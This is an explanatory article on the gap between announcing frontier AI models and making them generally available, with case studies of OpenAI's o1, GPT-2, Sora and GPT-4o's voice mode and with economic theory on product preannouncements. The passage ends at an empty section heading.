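# Gaps between the announcement and the general availability of frontier AI models

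## The steps from announcement to general availability

AI developers often show the public a new model weeks or months before most people can use it. OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), paying subscribers got a faster version on 9 December, but people in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area still had to wait.

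The release gap is the number of days between a model's announcement and its general availability. These gaps attract the most attention for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Journalists, lawmakers and forecasters judge the state of AI partly by developers' announcements and partly by the models they can try themselves, and during a release gap the two can support different conclusions.

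### The dates a model can have

Training ends when the developer stops adjusting the model's internal settings. The end date is imprecise because developers usually keep refining a model's behaviour after the main training run, a stage called post-training. Developers also seldom publish the date. For o1, the OpenAI model used as the worked example below, the commentator Alan D. Thompson (2024) estimated that training ended in June 2024. Companies seldom publish the date of first internal use either. Internal use, or internal deployment, means that a developer's own staff work with a model before its public release, or without any release at all.

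The announcement is the developer's first public statement that a named model, feature or result exists. Outside access can begin before the announcement. When OpenAI introduced o1, it disclosed that it had given the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom a research version of the model before its public release (OpenAI, 2024). This was vetted or trusted access, which means that only people or organisations approved by the developer can use the model.

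First paid access is the first day a customer can pay to use the model. It often coincides with general availability, when anyone in the supported countries can use the model, either free or at a listed price such as a monthly fee, without needing an invitation or a successful application. Access is tier-gated when only subscribers on a particular price plan can use the model.

When a model becomes available also depends on where users are and whether they are software developers. A model can reach some regions months after its main release. Developers can get access through the API, which lets them build the model into their own products, before or after the model is released in a consumer app.

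The word "preview" has been used for more than one of these steps. In February 2024 it referred to a set of Sora videos that people could watch. In September of that year, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that OpenAI had "released two major new preview models today", and subscribers could use them that evening.

### Release gap and capability lag

The release gap is the time a developer takes to make a particular product available for use after announcing it. Past gaps can help readers guess how long the next wait will be.

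Capability lag is the number of days from an announced result to the first generally available model, from any developer, that matches it. The capability frontier is the best performance any existing AI system has reached, and the public frontier is the best among generally available systems. When an announced result sets a new record, the capability lag is how long the public frontier took to match it.

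The lag and the release gap can differ in length. The lag is shorter if a rival matches the result before the original developer releases a model. If the developer never releases the model, the release gap never closes, but the lag still ends when another public model reaches the same score. If the released version is weaker than the announced one, the gap closes but the lag continues.

### A worked example: o1

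OpenAI built o1 to spend more time computing before it answers, which helps with mathematics, programming and science. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI's staff had called it "Strawberry". Rumours about the model circulated before the company acknowledged it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI published test scores for o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, to Plus and Team subscribers. Enterprise and Edu customers got it the following week.

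Developers needed to be on usage tier 5 to use the model through the API. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* (2024), that tier required developers to have been customers for more than 30 days and to have spent $1,000. Anyone who did both could qualify without OpenAI's approval, so the requirement worked more like a high price than like vetting.

The full o1 reached Plus and Team subscribers on 5 December, and Enterprise and Education customers again had to wait another week (VentureBeat, 2024). OpenAI released it in the API on 17 December, again starting with tier 5. OpenAI (2024) described the API model as "a new post-trained version" of the ChatGPT model from twelve days earlier.

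| What counts as the model | First available | Days from the 12 September announcement |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview in ChatGPT | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| The full o1 in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| The updated o1 in the API | 17 December 2024 | 96 |

The public could use a model of this new kind on the day of the announcement, so by that measure the gap was zero. The wait for the model that had achieved the published scores was 84 days. The 96-day figure also matters, because Epoch AI's page on o1 gives 17 December as the release date, and many estimates of progress use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. In DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's main database, each model has only one date field, defined as the date the model "was published or released", so it cannot record a gap between announcement and release.

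### What a published score refers to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers often use the AIME, an American mathematics exam of 15 problems for strong high-school students. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's technical post of 12 September, reports that o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, while o1-preview, the model that subscribers received, solved 44.6%.

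Scores also depend on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. When OpenAI had o1 answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose to 83%. With 1,000 answers per problem and a separate scoring system to choose among them, the same model reached 93%.

Most readers saw the scores in the product announcement, which gave 83% for the new reasoning model and 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, on what it called a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad. Both figures match the 64-answer results in the technical post. In one try, o1-preview scored 44.6%, 39 points below the advertised 83%. About 30 of those points came from the difference between the advertised model and o1-preview, and about 9 came from repeated answering. A subscriber could hardly have copied the procedure, because 64 attempts at each of 15 problems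 make 960 messages and the limit for o1-preview at launch was 30 a week. In December OpenAI began to sell extra test-time compute directly by including an "o1 pro mode", which computes for longer before answering, in a new $200-a-month plan.

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, and it may differ from the version released later. OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), which reports the model's safety tests, covers two checkpoints. OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations on the version it released on 5 December. Outside testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour and staff who tested for dangerous capabilities used a "near-final" checkpoint. OpenAI judged that their results still applied because only post-training had changed between the two versions. It did not explain which tests used which checkpoint until two weeks after publishing the card. By then, some readers had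 compared the tables and concluded that o1 was worse than o1-preview. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, attributed this confusion to the mismatch of versions.

o1's capability lag depends on which result is used. The 17 December version scored 79.2% on the AIME, above the announced 74.4%, so the lag was at most 96 days. If the 5 December version was already as good, which seems likely, the lag was 84 days. A rival is unlikely to have matched the announced performance earlier, because Epoch AI ranks o1 first among the 86 models it tracked at the time of release.

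GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gives two other estimates of the lag. With 64 answers per question, o1-preview scored 78.3% and o1 78.0%, so the lag was zero. With a single answer, OpenAI announced 77.3% for o1 in September and reported 75.7% for the December version, so under a strict definition of "matches" the public was still waiting. A usable definition has to allow a margin of a few points, because OpenAI's figure for o1-preview on the AIME also changed, from 44.6% to 42.0%, between its September and December posts.

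### Two measures that outlast single benchmarks

Models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, and after that the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks, currently 41 according to Epoch AI's overview, into a single score. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one common scale, using results from tests that several models took. AI models score higher by doing well on harder benchmarks.

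Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The full o1 scores 141. It ranked first in December 2024, but two years later it ranks 124th of 248, and the best score is 173.

The time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model itself works. Epoch AI lists a horizon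 of 38 minutes and 50 seconds for o1. The longest in its listing is 17 hours and 25 minutes.

Small differences between horizons mean little because the usual error is about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). o1's true horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 20 minutes to well over an hour. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

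Equal ratios between time horizons need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's current tasks are also becoming inadequate for measuring the longest time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, acknowledge that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

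Forecasters use measures like these to pose questions with definite answers. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. When a model has been announced but not released, the answer can depend on a single phrase in those rules. Suppose a question had asked whether an AI system would solve at least 74% of the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per problem, by the end of October 2024. The answer is yes if the rules accept a developer's own announcement, but o1 does not count if they require a generally available model, because its release was still five weeks away.

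### Two opposite errors

Readers of an announcement can mistake what it describes for a finished product that people can use. Someone who saw the 83% figure on 12 September 2024 and opened ChatGPT the same day got a different, weaker model. In its product post, OpenAI attributed the score to "the next model update" and warned that GPT-4o would remain more capable for many common tasks in the near term. But that qualification is easily lost when a headline repeats the number.

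The opposite error is to assume that the best model available to the public is the best that exists. A subscriber who judged the state of AI by o1-preview's results on the AIME that autumn would have underestimated it by about 30 points, because OpenAI had already measured a higher single-attempt score with an unreleased model. Even careful measurements can lead to this error if they cover only public models. METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and the estimate is sound. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and some releases never get one. METR cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

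An early announcement can lead people to mistake a result for a product, but it also gives outsiders one of their few chances to learn that more capable models exist than the ones they can use. If OpenAI had said nothing about o1 until 5 December, the public would have spent the preceding 84 days with a less accurate idea of what AI could do.

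## Why developers announce models before releasing them

A release gap results from a developer's decisions to announce a model early and to release it late. Economists have mostly studied early announcements, which they call preannouncements, in markets for computers and software. AI developers mostly explain why they release a model late. They may consider it dangerous, lack the computing power to offer it to everyone, or still be working on it.

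### How an announcement makes buyers wait

Many products become more useful as more people use compatible ones. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) studies what happens when a new, incompatible product challenges one that many people already own. The first people to switch lose the benefits of the old network and have to wait for the new one to grow, so buyers may stay with the old product even when switching would be better for everyone in the long run. This is called excess inertia. The opposite, excess momentum, occurs when buyers rush to the new product and strand the users of the old one.

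A made-up example shows what an early announcement changes. It uses the paper's formulas as they appear in Lai's *Notes on “Installed Base and Compatibility”* (2009). Suppose that one million people a year choose a computer program and keep it for good. The old program gives each user a yearly benefit of 2, plus 1 for every million people who use it. The new program has a higher base benefit of 5.5, but adds only 0.6 for every million people who use it. People discount future benefits at 10% a year, so a constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 10 today, and a benefit that starts at zero and grows by 1 every year is worth 100.

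| On the day the new program goes on sale | No announcement | Announcement two years earlier, and buyers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the old program | 10 million | 8 million |
| Users of the new program | 0 | 2 million |
| Value of the old program to the next buyer, if nobody else joins it | 120 | 100 |
| Value of the new program to the next buyer, if everyone after them joins it | 115 | 127 |

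Without an announcement, the next buyer prefers the old program even on the assumptions most favourable to the new one, and so does every later buyer, because the old program's network keeps growing. With an announcement, two million people wait for the new program. It then starts with a larger network and the old one stops growing, so buyers prefer the new program even though neither program has changed. Even those who wait longest, and have no program for two years, get a value of about 104 from waiting, compared with 100 from the old program.

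Buyers wait for the new program only if they expect others to wait too. A buyer who expects everyone else to keep buying the old program values the old program at 200 and buys it. In this example, the announcement makes a switch possible but not certain. Farrell and Saloner show that under stronger conditions an announcement can make a switch the only possible outcome.

The switch can also be a mistake. If everyone in the example had ignored the announcement, the buyer on launch day would have got 220 from the growing old program instead of 127 from the new one. Even a true announcement can therefore do harm. A seller could win the same buyers by cutting its price, as Lai points out in the notes, but an announcement costs it nothing.

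The model fits chatbots less well than operating systems, because one person's chatbot hardly improves when others use it too. It fits better where software developers build products on a company's API and share tools for it. But people may wait for a better product even without network effects. A company about to sign a one-year contract with one AI developer has reason to hesitate if another has just published higher scores.

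Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, tested the theory on DIVX, a pay-per-view alternative to the new DVD format. The American electronics chain Circuit City announced DIVX in September 1997 but did not sell it nationally for another year. DVD players could not play DIVX discs. After allowing for prices, seasons and the films available, they estimated that the announcement cut sales of DVD players by about 20% until December. The evidence is weak because the data cover only 39 months and the estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Any effect was also brief. By mid-1999, when Circuit City abandoned DIVX, retailers had bought at least 1.9 million DVD players and at most 165,000 DIVX players. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether the company meant to stall DVD or believed its own product was nearly ready.

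### Late products and false dates

Farrell and Saloner assume that announcements are true. In *Vaporware*, Levy (1996) asked when a company gains by announcing a false release date. Vaporware is software that misses its announced release date, usually by a long time, but Levy uses the word only for deliberately false announcements.

In Levy's model, a company will upgrade its product at date 3, 4 or 5, and customers do not know which. Just before an upgrade, they are willing to pay more for the company's current product because they expect its network to win. A company that can deliver only at date 5 therefore has an incentive to promise date 3, so that it earns the extra profit sooner. False dates are profitable only while customers believe them, and if date 3 passes without an upgrade, customers trust the company's next promise less.

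Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in a later paper also called *Vaporware*, found that a company's concern for its reputation can make its announcements partly informative about product quality, even though making them costs nothing. Announcements may also be aimed at rivals. In the model of *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, an established company may make a false announcement to discourage a competitor from developing the same product.

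A product's delay is easier to measure than the developer's reason for announcing it early. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004) report in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* that 47% of those products were more than three months late. Larger companies had fewer such delays. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that large companies are careful about their reputations and competition law, but large companies may also have fewer delays because they have more engineers.

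Wu and colleagues surveyed managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications about 113 preannounced products, of which 71% missed the promised date. Delays were longer when the company had announced the product to answer or forestall a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. They were shorter when departments worked together well and top management insisted on punctuality. There was weaker evidence that market leaders were more punctual.

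These delays start at the promised date, whereas a release gap starts at the announcement, so a model released on time a year after its announcement has a long gap and no delay. The survey also cannot cleanly separate bluffing from haste. A company hurrying to answer a rival is more likely to announce something half-developed, which will then be late even if the company made the announcement in good faith.

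### What an early announcement costs

In early 1983 Osborne Computer, which made one of the first portable computers, showed journalists its next model. Dealers heard about it and cancelled their orders for the current one, and the company went bankrupt that September. Losing current sales to a future product is now called the Osborne effect. This account may be too simple, because a former employee, Mike McCarthy, later blamed a rival computer with a larger screen that cost $400 less.

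Wu and colleagues found that products that threatened a company's existing sales were later, although they had expected the fear of losing those sales to make companies punctual. They suggest that managers put off replacing something that still sells well. They also cite an earlier study of 101 companies, in which announcing a delay reduced a company's market value by 5.25% on average.

The Osborne effect should be weaker for AI subscriptions. Existing ChatGPT Plus subscribers got o1 without buying anything new, so waiting for it gave them no reason to stop paying. Some may even have kept their subscriptions because of the announcement. For an AI developer, the larger drawback of announcing early is probably that it warns competitors. Rivals could learn the value of test-time compute from o1's published scores almost three months before the full release.

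### The safety argument

The best-known early case of an AI developer holding back a model for safety is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was releasing only a much smaller version because it feared malicious use of the full model.

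In May 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position and began to describe its approach to GPT-2 as a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. *GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI's summary from 20 August, lists the first three stages. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November.

| Stage, 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
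| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model 264 days after announcing it. The company wanted time between stages of the release to study risks and benefits, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. Selected research institutions studied the full model in the meantime. In August 2019, OpenAI expected to release the full model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

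According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI assessed its own policy and concluded that the staged release and the partnerships had helped it anticipate malicious uses and were worth repeating. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, which could mean that the caution worked or that the danger was always small.

Critics objected that other researchers could not check OpenAI's results without the model, and that anyone with enough money could rebuild it. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, supported the second objection in August 2019 by publishing their own replica of the full model. GPT-2's capability lag was therefore about six months, while its release gap was almost nine. For about the last two months of that gap, people could get the replica while OpenAI still withheld the original.

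In 2020, starting with GPT-3, OpenAI stopped offering its main language models for download and instead sold access through an API. The model stays on OpenAI's computers, where the company can filter requests and cut off customers who misuse it. Toby Shevlane called this approach "structured access" in a 2022 paper. Anthropic used a strict form of it, vetted access, for Claude Mythos Preview.

Structured access weakens the case for long gaps, since a developer that can withdraw a model needs less certainty before giving people access. OpenAI later went further, arguing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for releasing increasingly capable systems gradually, so that society has time to adapt and the company can learn from real use. On this view, a long wait followed by a large jump in capability is itself a risk.

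### Practical causes

A developer can finish a model and still lack the computers to run it for millions of people. It can then delay the release, charge more or limit use. The limit of 30 messages a week on o1-preview is consistent with such a shortage but does not prove one.

Developers may also announce a model before its safeguards are ready. A new ability, such as imitating voices, needs its own tests and filters, which may not exist when the ability first works. OpenAI cited both safeguards and capacity when it delayed GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024. Its original argument about GPT-2 was different, because it feared what people would do with a model it could no longer control. A delay for unfinished safeguards should end when engineers complete them.

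Finally, the product may be unfinished. Developers can test a checkpoint and publish its scores while they still have to finish training the model, make it cheaper to run, or build the app around it.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which models should wait | How long | What else should be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for customers | Those of developers whose rivals have just launched something, whatever the danger | Often longer than promised | Announcements close to rivals' launches; vague or missed dates |
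| Risk of misuse | Those with the most dangerous abilities | Until tests reassure the developer or others offer the same ability | Weaker versions first; vetted testers during the wait |
| Scarce computing power | Those that cost most to run | Until new hardware or a cheaper version arrives | Usage limits; access first for those who pay most |
| Unfinished safeguards | Those with a new kind of input or output | Weeks or months, ending when the filters work | The rest of the model released on time |
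| Unfinished product | The most novel | Hard to predict, even for the developer | A released model that differs from the announced one |

If regulation caused the gap, users would wait in some regions and not in others. The Osborne effect, in which announcing a new product reduces sales of the current one, could determine whether there is a gap at all. Developers that sell each new model separately should therefore announce closer to release than those that sell subscriptions.

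A delay can have several causes at once, and different causes can produce the same release pattern. For example, o1's two-step release could reflect caution about safety or an unfinished model. Comparing models from the same developer is more informative. If fear of misuse determines the wait, a model that is good at finding security flaws should wait longer than one that needs as much computing power but lacks that skill. If limited computing power determines the wait, both should wait equally long.

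## Sora and GPT-4o's voice mode

In the first half of 2024, OpenAI demonstrated two products before it was ready to release them to the public. Sora turned written descriptions into video. A new voice mode for ChatGPT, built on the GPT-4o model, held spoken conversations with almost no pauses. The release gap was 298 days for Sora and 134 days for the voice mode. Both demonstrations attracted a lot of attention, and journalists reported how people reacted and what they eventually received.

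### The Sora clips

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024 with a page of sample videos. Sora is a diffusion model, which generates a video by starting from something like static and removing the noise over many steps. According to OpenAI's *Sora*, the model worked on many frames at a time, so a person or object kept the same appearance even after briefly leaving the picture. Clips could last up to a minute.

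On the same day, OpenAI gave access to Sora to red teamers, who probe a model for harmful uses, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. It did not announce a release date. It explained that it wanted outside feedback and wanted the public to have some idea of what was coming. It also said Sora could get physics wrong, confuse left and right, or show a person biting a cookie that had no bite mark afterwards.

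OpenAI stated that Sora had generated every video on its Sora page directly, without modification. Even if that was true, the page could still mislead, because OpenAI chose the videos. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* reported that the company had shared a few dozen samples. Sora produced a different video each time, even from the same prompt, so anyone with access could run a prompt repeatedly and keep the best result. OpenAI did not state on the page how many attempts each clip took.

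Bloomberg's journalists saw less selective results soon afterwards, when they gave OpenAI four prompts of their own. The company ran two and said its researchers didn't have time for the others. One prompt asked for a parrot that flies through a jungle and lands to eat fruit with some monkeys. In the resulting video, the parrot turns into a monkey at the end, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*.

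A fuller account came from Shy Kids, a Toronto production company whose short film "Air Head" follows a man with a yellow balloon for a head. OpenAI published the film on 25 March among works by selected artists. Patrick Cederberg, who handled its post-production, described the process in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). Each clip took 10 to 20 minutes to generate. The balloon was sometimes the wrong colour or had a face on it, and the team corrected these faults by hand. A request for a panning camera worked about six times out of ten.

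Cederberg guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used. This is probably too high. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips of 10 to 20 seconds for a minute and a half of film, and even 900 clips of 20 seconds would make the ratio only 200 to 1. Three people had still made a polished short film in two weeks or less, so Sora was already useful to professionals who could discard nearly all of its output.

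Futurism complained that "Air Head" had involved more human work than OpenAI first suggested. In its current form, OpenAI's *Sora: first impressions* (2024) notes that the artists edited the videos and could modify what Sora generated.

### What subscribers got in December

On 9 December 2024 OpenAI released Sora Turbo, a new version of the model that differed somewhat from the one it had announced. The same happened with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a few months later.

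| | Before release | Sora Turbo, 9 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Time to make a clip | 10 to 20 minutes, by Shy Kids' account | Several minutes for 20 seconds at the highest resolution |
| Resolution | Usually up to 720p; Shy Kids worked at 480p to save time | Up to 1080p |
| Monthly allowance | None published | 50 videos at 480p on the $20 Plus plan, or fewer at 720p; ten times the usage on the $200 Pro plan |
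| Faults OpenAI admitted | Physics, cause and effect, left and right, events over time | Physics, complex actions over long durations |
| Users | Testers and selected artists | Plus and Pro subscribers outside most of Europe |

Willison first asked Sora for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. He reported in *Sora* (2024) that the pelican changed direction halfway through by morphing. He did not mind much, because he saw Sora as a tool for editing and remixing clips rather than for getting a finished video from one prompt.

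Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora doesn't feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* collected tests from other users, who were harsher. The video reviewer Marques Brownlee found that animals' front and rear legs swapped places as they walked. In another user's clip, a gymnast's arms, legs and head changed places during a tumble. When one user supplied a picture of a cat and asked Sora to make it run through a field, the cat stood still. In the most favourable test, a user filmed scissors opening and closing and had Sora move a crane's head in the same way.

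These results do not show that OpenAI released a worse model than it had demonstrated, and the only clear reduction is in clip length. Most of the faults are kinds that OpenAI had listed in February and Bloomberg had seen soon afterwards. In December people could run their own prompts for the first time, and they compared ordinary output with clips that OpenAI had picked. Their own examples were selected too, because people share obvious failures, such as a gymnast with migrating limbs, more than competent shots of a beach.

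Within hours of the launch, OpenAI stopped accepting new Sora accounts and gave no date for reopening, so many subscribers could not try it that week. If general availability means that any subscriber can sign up, the release gap was somewhat longer than 298 days.

The closed sign-ups fit one of the reasons OpenAI gave for the wait, the need for more computing power. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told users on Reddit that the company had needed to perfect the model, deal with safety and impersonation, and "scale compute". Bloomberg had earlier reported that OpenAI did not want to take safety risks in a year with so many elections, and that the model was not technically ready. All three factors seem to have contributed to the delay, but nothing on record shows how much each one mattered.

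Shortly before the release, a group of testers who objected to what they called OpenAI's "art washing" put up a web page that let anyone use Sora. It stayed online for about three hours.

Competitors made more progress than OpenAI in the ten months between Sora's announcement and its release. In April, fxguide still rated the clips from Runway, an American video-generation company, below Sora's in quality and length. By December, Digital Trends listed Runway's Gen-3 Alpha, Adobe's Firefly and Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, among the rivals that had spread in the meantime. It judged that many rivals made better clips, and faster, than OpenAI had promised. If both judgements are right, other companies caught up with Sora before OpenAI released it. But these are journalists' impressions of different clips, so nobody can say exactly when a rival caught up.

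OpenAI released a second version of Sora and a social media app in the autumn of 2025. The app went viral, according to AP (2026), but on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app. The website and app shut down on 26 April, 503 days after Sora's release, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* mentioned growing demand for computing power and said the research team would focus on simulating the world for robotics.

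Outsiders had little warning of Sora's closure. OpenAI added a video editor to Sora on 19 March, according to TechInformed (2026), five days before OpenAI announced the closure.

### Tyler Perry's soundstages

The most expensive known reaction to the Sora clips came from Tyler Perry, an American filmmaker who owns a large studio complex in Atlanta. Perry had planned an $800 million expansion with about a dozen new soundstages. On 22 February 2024, a week after the announcement, he told The Hollywood Reporter that the project was "indefinitely on hold because of Sora and what I'm seeing". Mollman's *OpenAI's latest tool prompts TV and movie mogul to halt $800M studio expansion* (2024) reports that Perry had heard for a year or so that such tools were coming, but had no idea what they could do until he saw the demonstrations.

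Tyler Perry said that filmmakers might no longer need to travel to locations or build sets, and that companies would choose the cheaper method if it could replace a television pilot costing $15 million or $35 million. He also worried about the people he had trained, and called for regulation to protect jobs. A journalist from The Hollywood Reporter, interviewed in KSJD's *After seeing OpenAI's Sora, Tyler Perry says jobs are going to be lost* (2024), agreed that Sora's clips had become required viewing in the industry.

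Perry had other reasons to be cautious. Only 38% of Atlanta's soundstages were occupied that February, according to a Bloomberg report cited by GlobeSt (2024), though Perry did not give the slowdown as a reason. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described a glut. Georgia had more than doubled its soundstage space since 2020, to nearly 4.4 million square feet, while streaming services were cutting their spending. Two film crew unions were also negotiating new contracts, and producers hesitated to start work that a summer strike might interrupt. A studio owner might have postponed the expansion without seeing a Sora clip, and technology is easier to cite in public than weak demand.

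The writer M.G. Siegler objected that Sora was not open to the public and would probably be so costly to run that few people could use it much. He was partly right. The price was modest, but the allowances were small and sign-ups closed on the first day. The objection matters less to someone deciding whether to build a soundstage, which has to earn back its cost over many years. Perry had to guess what video generators could do long after 2024, so it hardly mattered whether Sora went on sale in March or in December. The clips were more likely to mislead him about Sora's reliability. A viewer who did not know how much footage "Air Head" had required could easily think that Sora was closer to replacing a film crew than it was.

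Perry has continued to plan building projects. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fresh plans emerge for entertainment district near Tyler Perry Studios* (2025) reported a filing for a theatre, shops and offices on 38 acres next to the studio. In July 2026, three months after Sora's website closed, he announced that he was converting an existing soundstage for virtual production, in which actors perform in front of screens showing a digital setting. His partner in the project uses AI for some of the preparation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Neither project is the expansion he halted, but they suggest that he expected AI to change how studios use their space rather than make studios worthless.

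### A voice promised within weeks

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o live on 13 May 2024. Staff talked to the model, interrupted it and had it coach one of them through an algebra problem. Fortune (2024) reported that the audio frequently cut out and that the model at one point complimented a researcher's outfit in a flirtatious tone. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* that it planned to launch an alpha, or early test version, of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", with early access for Plus subscribers.

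| Date in 2024 | What happened | Days since the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | OpenAI demonstrates the voice mode and releases GPT-4o for text and images | 0 |
| 25 June | OpenAI puts back the first test, planned for late June, by a month | 43 |
| 30 July | A small group of Plus subscribers gets the voice mode | 78 |
| 24 September | OpenAI begins giving it to all Plus and Team subscribers outside much of Europe | 134 |
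| 22 October | Subscribers in the European Union, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein get it | 162 |
| December | Subscribers can show the voice mode live video or their screen | About 210 |

In a 25 June statement, which VentureBeat (2024) printed in full, OpenAI said it was still improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". It was also working on the user experience and preparing its computers to serve millions of people without slowing the conversation down. It now expected all Plus subscribers to have access in the autumn. According to Axios (2024), more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had examined the voice for safety problems by the end of July.

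OpenAI kept to this second timetable. The test began about a month late, as announced, and the general rollout started two days after the autumn equinox. The June forecast, which was more specific and came with a list of unfinished work, proved accurate, unlike the earlier "in the coming weeks."

European subscribers waited longer for Advanced Voice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers* listed the excluded countries in September. Windows Central (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred only to places that "require additional external review". The United Kingdom was on the list, but subscribers there got access before the end of the month, according to Neowin (2024).

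The September release also lacked some of what OpenAI had demonstrated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode now available in the EU* (2024) noted that it could not sing, hum or see through the camera. In May OpenAI had shown the model watching a child's drawings on a tablet and using them to teach mathematics. Video arrived in December, nearly seven months after the demonstration, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT mobile apps now support video and screensharing in Advanced Voice mode*. The actress Scarlett Johansson complained that "Sky", a voice OpenAI had used in the demonstrations, sounded like her. OpenAI paused the voice within days of the demonstrations but denied any imitation, as Altman explained in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024).

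The voice mode case fits two of the explanations for release gaps. OpenAI held its event the day before Google's annual developer conference, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024) described the timing as seemingly designed to steal attention from Google. Competition for customers would explain a vague promise made so close to a rival's event. But OpenAI released the text version of GPT-4o that day and held back only the new kind of output, which unfinished safeguards would explain. OpenAI may well have timed the demonstration to compete with Google and the release according to when the engineering was finished.

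OpenAI's announcement of the voice mode was not deliberately false. The faults on stage suggest that a real system was running live. At the end of June, a few users received the new voice by accident, and one recorded it telling a ghost story with thunder in the background. OpenAI confirmed the mistake, as Willison noted in *Accidental GPT-4o voice preview* (2024).

### The wrong voice

Two days after the demonstration, Willison noticed that many people thought they were already using the new voice mode. Subscribers who opened the app in May saw the label "4o" at the top of the screen and a headphone icon at the bottom, and assumed that the icon opened the new mode. It opened the older spoken conversation feature, which ChatGPT had offered since 2023 and which some of them were discovering for the first time.

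Willison's *ChatGPT in "4o" mode is not running the new features yet* (2024) explains how the old and new voice modes differ. In the old mode, Whisper converted the user's speech to text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. In the new mode, GPT-4o processed and produced audio directly, so it could respond to a speaker's tone and avoid the delays of converting speech to text and back. Users could also mistake the old image generator for the new one. GPT-4o could produce images, and OpenAI had published examples, but the app still sent every image request to the older DALL-E 3.

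OpenAI had said in its announcement that it was releasing text and image inputs and text outputs, with the rest to follow over "the upcoming weeks and months". Willison thought people were confused because most do not distinguish a model from the features of an app, and do not read documentation. On 16 May OpenAI added a notice, shown when a user first tapped the headphone icon, that the new voice mode was still to come.

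These users attributed a product they already had to the wrong model, which is different from mistaking a demonstration for a released product. Willison thought the old voice was impressive but nowhere near as good as the one in the demonstration, so someone who mistook it for the new one would have concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated. A gap between announcement and release can therefore make people underestimate an unreleased system even after they have seen it demonstrated.

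### Subscribers who paid early

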